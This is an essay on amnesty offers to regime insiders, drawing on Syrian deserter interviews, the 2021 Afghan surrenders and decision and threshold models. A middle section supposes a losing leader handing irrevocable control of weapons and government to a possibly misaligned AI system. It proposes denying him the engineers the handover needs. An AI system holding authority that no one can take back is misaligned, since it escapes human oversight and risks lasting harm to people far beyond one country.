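# Amnesty offers to regime insiders and soldiers

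## What an amnesty offer to insiders is and what it is meant to achieve

An amnesty offer to insiders is a promise to people who serve a ruler in danger of losing power in a war or revolt that they will escape punishment if they stop serving him. Insiders are the officers, officials, soldiers and specialists he depends on, such as a brigade commander, a central banker, a conscript at a checkpoint or an engineer who keeps the air-defence computers running. The outsider who makes the offer may be a foreign government, a rebel movement or a group of exiles who expect to govern next.

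An outsider who offers amnesty wants the leader to run short of people who will carry out his orders. The hope may be that the whole regime will collapse, or only that nobody will obey a particular order, such as to blow up a dam or fire a chemical shell. Rulers also offer amnesties to win back people who have left their side. *For Money or Liberty* (Ohl, Albrecht and Koehler, 2015) reports that by July 2015 the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, had lost so many men that he announced an amnesty for deserters, apparently to get them back into uniform.

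### Ways of leaving

An insider who shirks stays at his post but does less than his orders require. The Syrian regime was executing soldiers who shirked orders to put down demonstrations as early as April 2011. A deserter leaves without permission and without joining another side. One Syrian soldier deserted during home leave, and his mother and brothers wanted him to go back. A soldier who surrenders gives himself up to the enemy, as tens of thousands of Iraqis did to the American-led coalition in early 1991.

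Capitulation is the surrender of a whole unit under its commander on agreed terms. At Yorktown in 1781, the British general Charles Cornwallis surrendered his army under written articles that his officers had negotiated. He also asked that Americans who had joined the British go unpunished, but George Washington refused, saying this was a matter for the civil authorities. Soldiers can agree on the terms of a surrender, but an amnesty requires someone with power over the courts.

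Defection means leaving the leader's service and openly turning against him or joining his opponents. Brigadier General Mohamed Yahya Bitar defected in April 2012, when he joined the Free Syrian Army, the armed wing of the opposition. Ohl and colleagues also count senior officers who merely leave, because a general's post, unlike a conscript's, implies a commitment to the regime.

Which of these the outsider needs depends on his goal. A rebel army gains most from defectors, who bring training and sometimes weapons. If the outsider only wants a particular order to fail, desertion can be enough, or even an engineer who stays in his job and works very slowly.

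### What the outsider can offer

Amnesty is the most formal of the promises. OHCHR's *Rule-of-Law Tools for Post-Conflict States* (2009), a handbook from the UN human rights office, defines amnesties as legal measures that bar prosecution, and in some cases civil suits, against certain people or classes of people for specified past acts, or that cancel liability already established. Amnesties do not cover future crimes, because excusing those in advance would invite people to commit them. A pardon, by contrast, lifts the sentence but leaves the conviction standing. Since the Second World War, states have mostly adopted amnesties by executive decree or act of parliament, sometimes to carry out a peace agreement. Some amnesties are conditional, so that a rebel who takes up arms again can lose the benefit.

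Under UN policy and several widely ratified treaties, an amnesty may not shield people from prosecution for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity or gross violations of human rights such as torture and summary execution. It may cover treason, rebellion and sedition. A conscript or network engineer whose only offence was serving the regime can therefore receive a lawful amnesty, but a general who ordered the shelling of a town cannot, even though he may be the person the outsider most wants to win over.

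States still grant immunity for international crimes fairly often. *Amnesties and Inclusive Political Settlements* (Mallinder, 2018) examined 289 amnesties connected with armed conflict and peace-making, and found that 22 per cent granted such immunity while 23 per cent excluded international crimes. Amnesties for regime insiders were unusual. Most beneficiaries were members of rebel groups. State actors benefited from 72 of the 289 amnesties, and only 14 applied to them alone, perhaps because state actors have little to fear from the courts while their government is still fighting. A count of adopted amnesties will also miss most of the offers that matter here, because a movement that has not yet won can only promise a law it hopes to pass later.

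Insiders may also be offered immunity or safe conduct, which are looser than an amnesty. Immunity here means a promise not to prosecute or attack a particular person. It may have no legal basis, and a rebel commander can give it over the telephone. Diplomats and heads of state have a different kind of immunity, which comes with their office and shields them from foreign courts. Safe conduct is a promise that a person who surrenders in a stated way will not be harmed. In 1944 and 1945, Allied aircraft dropped passes over German lines bearing General Eisenhower's signature and instructions for Allied troops to disarm the bearer, feed him and move him out of danger. Such a pass protects the bearer when he surrenders but does not protect him from a later trial.

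Asylum protects an insider from people who want to punish him by letting him stay in another country. The Syrian pilot Hassan Hamada flew his MiG-21 to Jordan in June 2012 and applied for asylum on arrival. Money can replace a lost salary or serve as a reward. In 1953 American commanders in Korea offered $50,000 for any MiG-15 that a pilot delivered, and $100,000 for the first one. The North Korean pilot who landed one near Seoul that September received the $100,000 but said he had never heard of the offer.

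A post in the next government appeals to people who care about their standing as much as their safety. The 1999 Lomé agreement in Sierra Leone gave the rebel leader Foday Sankoh an amnesty and the chairmanship of a commission over the country's minerals, with the rank of vice president, but it failed to end the war. Sanctions relief appeals to senior officials with assets abroad. Riad Hijab, Assad's prime minister, fled in August 2012, and the US Treasury took him off its sanctions list the same month.

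A foreign government can independently grant asylum, pay money and lift its own sanctions, but it cannot bind the courts of the leader's country, where most insiders would stand trial. Protection from those courts requires a promise from whoever will govern the country next, so a serious offer tends to combine commitments from more than one party.

### Gambling for resurrection

Outsiders turn to the insiders partly because the leader may have stopped responding to ordinary threats. Political scientists describe such a leader as "gambling for resurrection." Because he would lose everything even in an ordinary defeat, he takes a dangerous course that is unlikely to succeed.

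Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, derived the effect from a formal model in which the public must control a chief executive who knows more than it does about a foreign conflict. The public cannot tell whether a decision to fight was sensible when the executive made it, so it judges by the result and removes executives whose wars go badly. The threat of removal deters reckless wars, but it also gives an executive whose war is failing a reason to continue when a well-informed public would stop, because he would lose his job if he stopped.

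Many rulers risk losing much more than their job. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out*, compiled data on how leaders lost office and what happened to them. About 8 per cent of those who left in the regular way suffered exile, jail or death, compared with 80 per cent of those whom opponents removed irregularly, for instance by a coup.

A simple calculation shows how this affects a leader's choices. Suppose he values staying in power at 100, a quiet retirement at 50, and exile, prison or death at 0. (These values are invented; the odds are from Goemans.) A leader who expects a regular exit has a 92 per cent chance of a quiet retirement, so giving up now is worth 0.92 × 50 = 46. A leader who expects a coup or a rebel victory has a 20 per cent chance, so giving up now is worth 0.20 × 50 = 10. If either fights on instead, he has a chance *p* of keeping power and gets 0 if he fails, so fighting on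 is worth 100*p*. The first leader should fight on only if *p* is above 46 per cent, while the second should do so if it is above 10 per cent. The calculation leaves out the soldiers and civilians who die in the fighting.

This calculation is simplified. Leaders with the most to answer for may also be the ones only a coup can remove, so the manner of removal may not explain the whole gap between 8 and 80 per cent. Cornered rulers also do not always gamble. In an earlier book, *War and Punishment*, Goemans expects full autocracies to back out of losing wars much as democracies do, though autocrats do so to avoid being overthrown by enemies at home. He expects gambling mainly from mixed regimes, in which several groups compete but much of the population has no access to power. For civil wars, Prorok (2013) argues that leaders are tempted to gamble when both their own supporters and their opponents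 hold them responsible for the war, because they can expect punishment if it goes badly.

### Exile for the leader and amnesty for his staff

*Amnesty A Blessing in Disguise* (2020), published by the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, lists among the possible benefits of amnesties encouraging fighters to abandon an armed struggle and encouraging dictators to give up power. These affect a leader's decision to fight on in different ways. An offer of safe exile to the leader raises what he gets by giving up. If he values exile at 40, he needs a 40 per cent chance of victory before fighting on makes sense, up from 10 per cent without the offer. An offer to his insiders doesn't change what he gets by giving up, but it lowers *p*, his chance of victory, because he has fewer people to fight with.

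Exile has long been a way out for rulers losing power. Idi Amin fled Uganda in 1979 as his enemies marched on the capital, and lived comfortably in Saudi Arabia until his death. *The Price of Justice* (Krcmaric 2014), a conference draft, argues that safe exile has been harder to promise since 1998, when British police arrested the former Chilean ruler Augusto Pinochet. Charles Taylor of Liberia gave up power in 2003 for a supposedly safe exile in Nigeria, but Nigeria handed him over in 2006 under pressure from Western governments, and an international court sentenced him to fifty years in prison.

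Krcmaric compares leaders who presided over mass killing with those who did not. From 1960 to 1997, the two groups were about equally likely to go into exile. From 1998 to 2010, the first group was about seven times less likely to do so. The finding rests on a before-and-after comparison around one date, so anything else that changed for brutal rulers in the late 1990s would also affect the result. Still, the mechanism is plausible. If it holds, the rulers most inclined to gamble are also the hardest to persuade to leave, and the people around them are the obvious target for an offer.

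### Why a losing leader might trust an untrustworthy machine

Artificial intelligence adds a new kind of long-odds bet. A leader who is short of time and loyal officers could carry out a handover, giving an AI system authority that people previously held over missile batteries, cyber operations or government decisions. He may have good reason to think the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its operators did not intend, and may know that nobody could take the authority back.

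That knowledge hardly restrains the leader in the calculation above. Suppose he has a 5 per cent chance of staying in power by ordinary means, and a handover would raise it to 15 per cent, but the other 85 per cent includes a real risk of the system doing lasting damage far beyond his borders. If he can get 46 by giving up, he will refuse the handover. If he can get only 10, he will prefer giving up to fighting on by ordinary means, but prefer the handover to both. The risk of disaster doesn't change his choice, because he already valued his own defeat at zero.

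A leader who cares what happens to his children or his cause would count the disaster as a loss, and might not take the bet. No ruler is known to have made such a bet, so the worry rests on an analogy with lost wars and on the assumption that the leader thinks the system could help him.

### The denial argument

A handover takes work. Somebody has to connect the system to the weapons, give it the credentials it needs and keep the computers running, and the leader probably cannot do any of this himself. The denial argument is the claim that amnesty offers can stop a reckless handover by taking away the staff it needs. If the specialists go, a leader may want to gamble as badly as ever and have no means of doing it. The argument has five premises:

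1. **The offer reaches insiders, and they believe it.** A specialist inside a closed facility has to hear of the promise, and has to think that whoever made it will keep it after the war.
2. **Those who believe it want to leave, and can.** Some are loyal or well paid. Others would go tomorrow but for the guards, or for what would happen to their families.
3. **Enough of them leave together.** One missing engineer is a nuisance to the leader, and his colleagues may be waiting to see what happens to him.
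4. **Those who leave are ones the leader cannot replace.** The departure of a thousand conscripts may matter less than that of ten people who know how the system works, unless other staff, foreign contractors or the AI system itself can do their jobs.
5. **The offer does not provoke something worse.** A leader who sees his specialists slipping away could rush the handover while he still has some left.

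The argument works only if all five conditions hold at once. If each had an independent 70 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all five would be about 17 per cent. They are surely not independent, since insiders who believe an offer will also expect their colleagues to act on it. The outsider may also be content with less than full success. If the loss of a few engineers delays a handover by a month, and the leader falls within that month, the offer has worked.

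## Why an individual officer or soldier leaves or stays

The denial argument starts with one person's decision to leave or stay. The leader's enemies promise to spare a colonel or a network engineer if he leaves. The guards may catch him as he tries, and even if he gets away, the leader's enemies may not keep their promise. If he stays, the leader may survive and look after him, or fall and leave him to the victors.

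### The choice as an inequality

He does better by leaving if

*e* × *c* × *S* − (1 − *e*) × *P* > *q* × *L*

where

- *e* is the chance that he gets out uncaught;
- *c* is the chance that whoever made the promise keeps it;
- *S* is the value he puts on safety;
- *P* is the cost to him of capture;
- *q* is the chance that the leader survives;
- *L* is the value of having stayed loyal to a leader who survives.

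An officer or soldier gets the baseline payoff of zero if he escapes but nobody honours the promise, or if he is still at his post when the leader falls. Capture is worse, so its payoff is negative.

Some invented numbers illustrate how the parts interact. Let *S* be 60, since life abroad is safe but probably poorer, and let *P* and *L* both be 100.

| Situation | *e* | *c* | Value of leaving | He leaves if *q* is below |
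|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good route, trusted promise | 0.9 | 0.8 | 43.2 − 10 = 33.2 | 0.33 |
| Good route, doubtful promise | 0.9 | 0.3 | 16.2 − 10 = 6.2 | 0.06 |
| Guarded route, trusted promise | 0.7 | 0.8 | 33.6 − 30 = 3.6 | 0.04 |

An officer who gives his leader one chance in five leaves if he has a good route and trusts the promise, and otherwise stays.

On these numbers, escape (*e*) matters more than trust (*c*). With a good route and a trusted promise, an extra percentage point of *e* adds about 1.5 to the value of leaving, while an extra point of *c* adds about 0.5. A safer route both raises his chance of reaching safety and lowers his chance of capture. If *e* is below about 0.68, leaving has negative value, and he stays even if he is certain that the leader will fall. Complete trust in the promise would lower that threshold only to about 0.63. A better-drafted amnesty may therefore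 have no effect on a specialist in a guarded compound until someone also gives him a way out.

### Why the offer needs a deadline

So far, an officer who waits too long has received nothing. Suppose instead that he expects the victors to grant the same immunity to people who stayed until the end. If the leader survives, waiting brings him 100. If the leader falls, he accepts the offer then, with no checkpoint to cross, and gets *c* × *S* = 0.8 × 60 = 48. Waiting is therefore worth at least 48 whatever the leader's chances, while leaving now is worth 33. He waits, and so does everyone else in his position, even those who are sure the regime will fall. An outsider who generously leaves the offer open removes the reason to accept it early, when leaving could still do some good.

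A deadline before the leader's fall restores the original comparison, in which he leaves if *q* is below 0.33. But he has to believe the deadline will hold. If he thinks the leader has a one in five chance of staying in power, a 35 per cent chance that the victors will reopen the offer is enough to make him wait. He has some reason to expect them to reopen it, since a new government will need people who can run the power stations and command the garrisons.

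Deadlines also have a drawback, because an insider who misses one has nothing left to gain by leaving and may fight on for the same reason as his leader. An outsider could reduce this problem by making late surrender worth something, but less than early surrender. If the late offer brings the officer 20 instead of 48, he still leaves early when *q* is below about 0.17, and those who hesitate still have some reason to surrender after the deadline.

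### The evidence from Syria

This calculation about whether to leave or stay can be compared with what soldiers did in Syria. Protests against Assad began in March 2011, and he ordered the army to put them down. Soldiers began deserting within months, and some helped found the Free Syrian Army and brought their military training to it.

Ohl and colleagues cite an estimate of up to 100,000 deserters by July 2014, not counting recruits who never reported for duty. Their source, Gaub (2014), in *Syria's Military*, gives a range of 20,000 to 100,000. Desertion and combat casualties together reduced the army from 295,000 active troops to 120,000 over the three years to spring 2014. Deserters would account for more than half of that loss under the high estimate and about a ninth under the low one.

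The best evidence on why they left comes from interviews that Ohl and colleagues held in 2014 and 2015 with about 90 former soldiers and officers in Jordan, Lebanon and Turkey. According to the team's summary on the political science site Good Authority, the interviewees were aged 26 to 66 and ranged in rank from private to major general. About half were conscripts and half volunteers, and two-thirds had taken part in operations against the uprising.

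Syrian deserters are hard to find and have good reason to be careful. According to the *Online Appendix* to *Exit, Resistance, Loyalty* (2016), a related article from the same fieldwork, the researchers started from a few contacts, such as two human rights organisations in the Jordanian city of Irbid, and asked each person to suggest others. Many interviewees refused to be recorded. In Lebanon, where deserters felt especially exposed, local assistants handed out an anonymous questionnaire. Sixty of the interviews used it, so a percentage from this research often represents only a few people.

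The larger weakness is that the interviews include only men who got out, not those who stayed loyal or died trying to leave. We can learn from them what deserters remember about their decision, two or three years later and in exile, but not how deserters differed from the comrades they left behind.

### Fear and conscience

Almost all the deserters whom Ohl and colleagues met gave moral reasons for leaving. They had seen the army attack civilians, and some had taken part. Exiles have a motive to tell their story this way, but the explanation is believable for men whose commanders had sent them against crowds of demonstrators. Conscience makes *L* smaller in the inequality, because staying under a leader who wins is worth less to a man who hates the work.

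Albrecht and Koehler (2018), in *Going on the run*, found that soldiers' moral grievances built up over time, but fear for their own safety was the more effective trigger for leaving. Soldiers could keep serving for months despite moral objections, then leave when they thought staying might get them killed.

The inequality still needs a term for the danger of staying. Suppose the officer has a 10 per cent chance of dying at his post, and that death, like capture, counts as a loss of 100. With a good route and a doubtful promise, he now leaves if *q* is below 0.18 instead of 0.06. With a guarded route and a trusted promise, the threshold rises from 0.04 to 0.15. A promise that seemed too weak to persuade anyone can therefore become good enough when the shelling gets closer, even if the promise itself hasn't changed.

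Albrecht and Koehler also report that opportunities to desert and the presence of safe havens fail to explain individual decisions. This is weak evidence against giving *e* so much weight, because everyone in their sample had escaped to a neighbouring country, and the effect of having a way out is hard to measure among people who all found one. They describe their test of existing explanations as a plausibility probe, a first check of whether an idea deserves a proper test.

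Albrecht gives surveillance a larger role in his own account of the war as a whole. In The Washington Post's *Why some (but not all) Middle East militaries stand by their leaders* (2016), he writes that Assad's commanders limited desertion in spring 2011 by having overlapping intelligence services watch and punish their men. As that control weakened, large numbers of lower-ranking soldiers left. Both findings could be true. Weaker surveillance may explain why many more soldiers left in 2012 than in 2011, and fear may explain why a particular man left when he did.

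The timing also fits the idea that people leave when they expect the leader to fall. Most of the interviewees left between late 2011 and early 2013, and by the summer of 2012 many observers expected Assad to fall quickly. But the army turned to full-scale war in the same months, so danger and disgust were rising while *q* was falling, and the dates alone cannot separate their effects.

### Relatives and friends

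Albrecht, Koehler and Ohl (2016) argue in *From disaffection to desertion* that soldiers already had opinions about whether leaving was worth the risk, and that friends and relatives persuaded them to act on those opinions. What these people told a soldier, and whether he could make sense of the information he had, mattered more than simply having the information.

Some soldiers raised *e* by bribing the officers whose job was to keep it low. One conscript telephoned a cousin in the Free Syrian Army, who told him to get himself posted to Hama, where the rebels could help him. He paid his officer 50,000 Syrian pounds to send him there instead of to Daraa. Most of the interviewees reported monthly incomes of 10,000 to 25,000 pounds, so this was probably two to five months' income. Other men bribed their way to five days' leave or a longer convalescence and used the time away to escape.

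This is discouraging for outsiders who plan to broadcast an offer. A leaflet gives a soldier information, but a cousin on the other side can tell him whether the rebels treat deserters decently and which road is open that week. An engineer whose friends all work in the same compound has nobody like that to ask.

Concern for relatives can also keep a man from leaving. Syria Revisited's *The Failed Defection of Salman Duwaier* translates an account by a defector who knew Duwaier, a first lieutenant in a tank division who by all accounts detested the regime. In January 2013 he was in Idlib's central prison, which rebels had surrounded. They contacted him ten times, the last time three days before the assault, and told him he had only to walk fifty metres to men who would meet him. He said that his father had recently had a heart operation and that he was afraid for him. He died when the rebels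 stormed the prison. The narrator wrote to persuade families in his home province to pull their sons out of the army, so he had reason to stress how easy the escape would have been. But if he is roughly right, Duwaier stayed despite an excellent chance of getting out and a promise from people he knew.

His case also shows that the inequality is incomplete. It counts the harm from capture only for people who are caught, but the security services can punish a man's family because he escaped. They reportedly arrested and tortured the son of one Sunni general before the general defected. If an officer puts the harm his escape would bring to his family at 33 or more, he will stay even with the good route and the trusted promise. Some Syrian officers who had long since decided to leave stayed in uniform until they could get their relatives out, so an offer that includes safe passage for a wife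 and parents may matter more to them than a pardon.

The punishment for a failed attempt also depends on what the outsider asks the man to do. According to the European Union's asylum agency, EUAA, Syria's Military Penal Code allows one to five years in prison for desertion in peacetime and up to twice as long in war. A deserter who leaves the country in wartime can get fifteen years, and one who goes over to the enemy can get life in prison or the death penalty. If *P* is 50 for a man who only goes home and 100 for a defector, the first leaves by a guarded route when *q* is below 0.19 and the second when it is below 0.04. In practice the authorities often ignored these distinctions. *Flee or Fight*, a conference paper on Syrian deserters, mentions summary executions of men who tried to walk away from their units and failed.

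### What officers stood to lose

The financial stakes of leaving are very different for conscripts and career officers. Ohl and colleagues asked soldiers whether they had worried about supporting their families without their military income. Half of the conscripts said they had, compared with 82 per cent of the volunteers. Many volunteers came from poorer families and had done much better than their fathers. Of the 29 who answered, 25 had considerably more education than their fathers, compared with 15 of the 32 conscripts. The army had given the volunteers a career, subsidised loans and a pension.

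Senior officers had far more to give up. One said he would lose a good salary, several cars and a beautiful farm if he defected. An air force colonel said he had earned 40,000 pounds a month and enjoyed a fifteen-day holiday in France. The war also let officers make money illegally by selling fuel and leave and taking bribes from soldiers who were afraid of night patrols. A captain who had fled to Turkey said the men still in their posts were the ones profiting.

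If a conscript's *L* is set at 20 and everything else in the model stays the same, leaving by a good route with a trusted promise is worth 33 to him. That is more than he could get even from a leader who was certain to survive, so he leaves however he expects the war to go. With a guarded route, he leaves if *q* is below 0.18, whereas the officer leaves only if it is below 0.04. Albrecht drew a similar conclusion about commanders from his interviews. At the start of an uprising, when the outcome is unclear, they prefer the limited but certain rewards of staying in the elite to a gamble on doing better outside it.

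Senior officers may also trust the promise less, since a lawful amnesty cannot cover the worst crimes. For all these reasons, an offer made on equal terms to the whole army will mostly attract the people the leader can most easily spare. That is a problem for the denial argument, although even a well-paid AI engineer probably has no such crimes to answer for.

Some officers left only when they could no longer stay. One captain used his post at a military airport's fuel depot near Damascus to sell fuel to rebels, and defected only after the authorities caught and arrested him. Another officer, who secretly supported the uprising in Palmyra, was tortured and held in a cell for weeks before a friend paid 250,000 pounds for his release.

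### Bidding for the same men

Assad raised pay three times. In March 2011 he gave public employees another 1,500 pounds a month, about $32 at the time, plus 30 per cent for those earning less than 10,000 pounds and 20 per cent for the rest. In June 2013 he added 40 per cent on the first 10,000 pounds of salary and 20 per cent on the next 10,000, or 6,000 pounds for someone earning 20,000. He added another 4,000 pounds in January 2015. Rising food prices, which by one estimate went up as much as 169 per cent in some months, offset most of these raises.

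He also paid for information about likely deserters, which worsened *e* by giving every comrade a reason to inform. About 15 per cent of the interviewees said someone had offered them cash to stay, which is about nine men if the figure refers to those who filled in the questionnaire. All of them left anyway. The sample could not include men who took the money and stayed, so it tells us little about whether the bonuses worked.

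Assad also used amnesties. In November 2011 he pardoned draft dodgers who reported to a recruitment centre within sixty days, and in July 2015 he issued an amnesty for deserters. Such offers may encourage desertion, because a soldier thinking of running can expect a later amnesty to let him come home if things go badly abroad.

The Syrian rebels' foreign backers also offered money. At a meeting in Istanbul in April 2012, Saudi Arabia and Qatar promised to fund opposition fighters' salaries. The Christian Science Monitor's *Syria 'friends' to pay salaries of rebels fighting Assad* reported that observers saw the fund as a way to get more soldiers to change sides. A junior officer who served with the Free Syrian Army remembered a wage of $50 a month.

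Colonels who went to Jordan did better only at first. One received 475 dinars a month, about $670, which soon fell to 150 dinars. Another got two payments from Saudi Arabia and then nothing. A third said that Arab governments urged officers to defect in 2011 and 2012, but that defectors got $600 and then faced extreme hardship. He thought that officers in Syria wanted to leave but stayed because they saw how the defectors were living. If he is right, the backers lowered *c* for every colonel still in Syria by saving a few thousand dollars.

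The evidence on these payments is somewhat inconsistent. Albrecht, Koehler and Ohl write in their summary for Good Authority that no respondent reported being offered money to desert or defect, but in their longer paper they write that promises of money abroad had led some officers to leave. Perhaps the colonels were acting on general encouragement, or on what they had heard about others, and did not count this as a personal offer. Either way, few men seem to have left for the money.

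The payments to fighters also rewarded joining the rebels, although desertion was enough for anyone who only wanted Assad's army to shrink. Roughly half of the interviewees left the country rather than fight him. Others joined rebel groups partly because they had no other income, and the jihadist groups had more money. Ohl and colleagues therefore recommended helping deserters to live without fighting, along with targeted payments to persuade mid-ranking officers to leave. An outsider who only needs engineers to stop work has even less reason to require them to join the other side.

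The United States offered senior Syrian officials a way off its sanctions list. On 18 July 2012 the Treasury Department blocked the property of 29 of them, including Prime Minister Riyad Hijab. He left three weeks later with his family, and the Free Syrian Army helped them reach Jordan, according to International Business Times' *US Treasury Lifts Sanctions Against Former Syrian PM Riyad Hijab*. When the Treasury took him off the list, it urged others to follow him and said it named individuals partly to make them reconsider their position. The freeze may have had little to do with his decision, since arranging to get his whole family over the border may well have taken more than three weeks.

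State Department officials said that lifting sanctions on Syria's former prime minister had no bearing on what the Syrians fighting Assad might decide about holding former officials accountable (The Jerusalem Post, *US lifts sanctions on Syria's former prime minister*). Much of *c* was therefore outside Washington's control.

### Why the army survived the departures

At least 70 senior Syrian officers announced their defection between June 2011 and March 2013, mostly on social media. The most famous was Manaf Tlass, a general in the elite Republican Guard whose father had been Assad's defence minister. He left with 23 other officers and explained himself in a video in July 2012. Other defectors included the first Syrian in space and the first woman to defect among officers from the Alawite religious minority, to which Assad belongs. Former prime minister Riyad Hijab told reporters that the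 regime was falling apart and controlled only 30 per cent of the country, but Assad's army held on until 2024.

Roughly half of the 70 were colonels, and many had worked on the staff of the infrastructure and logistics branches. Few commanded combat troops, so Ohl and colleagues conclude that their departure had little effect on the army's cohesion or ability to fight. The denial argument depends on technical and support staff like these leaving. The army could evidently replace these men or manage without them, but 70 departures scattered across a large organisation over nearly two years are a much weaker test of the argument than ten people leaving a single control room.

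Senior politicians were even easier to replace. Within about a week of Hijab's flight, Assad had replaced him as prime minister with the health minister, Wael al-Halqi. RTTNews' *Treasury Lifts Sanctions On Defected Syrian Premier* noted that al-Halqi too was already under American sanctions. By then, 26 senior military and security officials had left, along with three cabinet members, four members of parliament and eight diplomats.

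Gaub thinks that desertion rarely breaks an army. She puts the rate at 20 to 30 per cent among Napoleon's troops and on both sides of the American Civil War. In her view, desertions in Syria strengthened cohesion among the remaining troops, because the most committed soldiers stayed. The Syrian army disbanded several weakened brigades and locked down units it thought vulnerable. It fought mainly with about 50,000 men from formations that Assad had always relied on to protect the regime, with help from Hezbollah and Iran.

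Officers who took their units with them would have been the greater danger to Assad. In Yemen in 2011, General Ali Mohsen turned against the president and brought his division with him, partly because he paid his men's salaries himself. When Gaub wrote in July 2014, Syrian officers had left without their units, and ordinary soldiers had mostly left alone. One deserter told fifteen fellow soldiers, all Sunnis like him, about his plan, and only one of them went with him.

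## Why insiders wait for each other

An officer deciding whether to leave has to guess what his colleagues will do. Guards who can stop one man at the gate may not be able to stop fifty, and a leader who has lost fifty officers is less likely to survive. Both *e*, the officer's chance of getting out uncaught, and *q*, the leader's chance of survival, therefore depend on how many others go. This is a coordination problem, because even if every officer would leave as long as enough others did, they may all stay, each waiting for the rest.

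The invented numbers from the previous section can show how long an officer might wait. Suppose he has a guarded route, so *e* starts at 0.7, and he gives the leader an even chance of surviving (*q* = 0.5). Each colleague who leaves before him raises *e* by one percentage point, up to a limit of 0.9, and lowers *q* by one point. If he trusts the promise of safety (*c* = 0.8), he leaves once 19 others have gone. If he doubts it (*c* = 0.3), he waits until 44 have gone. A more believable promise may therefore not make him leave immediately, but it may make him leave after far fewer of his colleagues have.

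### Thresholds

The sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before he does. He wrote mostly about riots, but he also meant the model to apply to strikes, migration and walking out of a boring lecture.

"Threshold Models of Collective Behavior", by Mark Granovetter, uses the example of 100 people milling around in a square. The same reasoning applies to 100 officers in a barracks. If one officer will leave unprompted, another once one has left, a third once two have left, and so on up to 99, each departure sets off the next and the barracks empties. But if the second officer's threshold is two departures instead of one, the first officer leaves, nobody is willing to go second, and the other 99 stay.

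In this example, a public amnesty offer would lower every threshold by one, though never below zero. The officer whose threshold had risen to 2 would be back at 1, so he would follow the first man out, and the barracks would empty again. But if the two officers after the first had both started with thresholds of 3, the offer would make no difference, because their thresholds would still be 2 and only one man would have left.

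| Thresholds of the 100 officers | Leave without the offer | Leave with the offer |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 … 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 … 99 | 1 | 100 |
| 0, 3, 3, 3, 4 … 99 | 1 | 1 |

The average threshold is almost the same in these garrisons (49.50, 49.51 and 49.53), yet the offer is unnecessary in one, decisive in another and useless in the last. An outsider whose offer failed at the last garrison might conclude that the officers were loyal, even though an offer that lowered their thresholds by two would have emptied the garrison. Granovetter warned against inferring people's dispositions from the outcome in this way.

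He also gave the general rule. If *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and a share *r* has already left, then the share gone at the next step is *F*(*r*). Departures stop when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Where the second officer's threshold is 2, one per cent have left and only one per cent have a threshold of one per cent or lower, so no one else leaves.

Nobody can look these thresholds up, and the people who hold them have good reason to conceal them. Kuran (1989) pointed out that the fall of the Shah of Iran in the revolution of 1978–79 surprised the CIA, the KGB and even Ayatollah Khomeini, who had organised the revolution from exile. His later article on the East European revolutions of 1989, *Now out of Never*, traces such surprises to people hiding their dislike of their governments. They misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising and made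 the governments look invincible. In a barracks where colleagues inform on each other, an officer could easily believe that he is the only one who wants to leave.

This theory is weak because it can be made to fit almost any outcome after the event. Whether an army collapsed or held, someone can find thresholds that would have produced that result. The simple version also keeps the thresholds fixed, whereas a real leader could raise everyone else's by shooting the first man who left.

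### Public and private offers

Suppose ten engineers would each walk out if the other nine did. An outsider secretly telephones each of them with an offer of amnesty. Nobody walks out, because none of them knows whether the others have heard the offer. If the outsider tells each one that he called the others too, it helps a little, but an engineer may still wonder whether his colleagues believe that he got the call. An announcement over the canteen loudspeaker removes this doubt, because everyone hears it and sees the others hearing it. The offer is then common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on.

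If an outsider announces an amnesty offer by loudspeaker, the guards hear it too and can lock the gates. A private call gives the leader less warning and lets an insider, such as an engineer, ask about the route out and his family. An outsider may want to use both methods, announcing the offer publicly and arranging the details privately.

Naunihal Singh applies this idea to military coups in his book *Seizing Power*. According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, he draws on Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge. War on the Rocks notes that he rejects the two usual pictures of a coup, as a battle or as a violent election. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that an officer woken by news of a coup finds it hard to judge whether the plotters can win, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. In an interview quoted in Marginal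 Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), Singh says that officers above all want to avoid a civil war.

A competent plotter therefore announces that the whole military is already behind him and that resistance is futile. Singh calls this "making a fact", and Australian Outlook describes it as a bluff about how much of the army has already joined. Plotters seize the main television and radio stations to make the claim and shut down the others so that nobody can contradict it. Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook* that the failed 2016 coup in Turkey was a textbook case of plotters failing to do this.

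An officer can learn from an amnesty offer what will happen to him if he leaves, but he also wants to know who else is leaving. After fleeing Syria in 2012, Riad Hijab tried to supply that kind of news by saying that Assad's regime was falling apart. A coup plotter needs people to believe his bluff for only a few hours, but Hijab needed officers to believe his claim for months, while they could see that Assad was still in Damascus.

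### Afghanistan in 2021

The Taliban were better at this. In February 2020 the United States agreed with them in Doha, Qatar, to withdraw its forces from Afghanistan. According to the Press Herald, Taliban leaders began approaching some of the government's lowest-ranking officials in rural villages early that year. Afghan officials often called the resulting deals ceasefires, but the Taliban were offering money for weapons. An Afghan special forces officer said that some of the first men to meet them only wanted the money, while others thought the Doha agreement assured the Taliban's return to power and wanted to be on the winning side. The Americans had, in effect, publicly lowered *q* for every Afghan soldier at once.

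Surrenders multiplied after President Biden confirmed the US withdrawal from Afghanistan in April 2021. The Irish Times' *Taliban force growing number of Afghanistan forces to surrender* reported that at least 26 outposts and bases in four provinces had surrendered through negotiations since 1 May. The Taliban first cut the roads to an outpost. Officials from their "Invitation and Guidance Committees" then telephoned the commander, and sometimes his family, while village elders carried the message in person. In Laghman province, where some police had gone five months without pay, seven outposts surrendered after ten days of talks, and the Taliban let at least 120 soldiers and police go to the government-held provincial centre. One elder said they had guaranteed the men's lives without putting anything in writing.

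In several cases the committees also gave surrendering men civilian clothes and about $130 each. They filmed the men promising not to rejoin the security forces, took down their phone numbers and relatives' names, and vowed to kill anyone who went back. This gave the Taliban one-sided leverage over the men.

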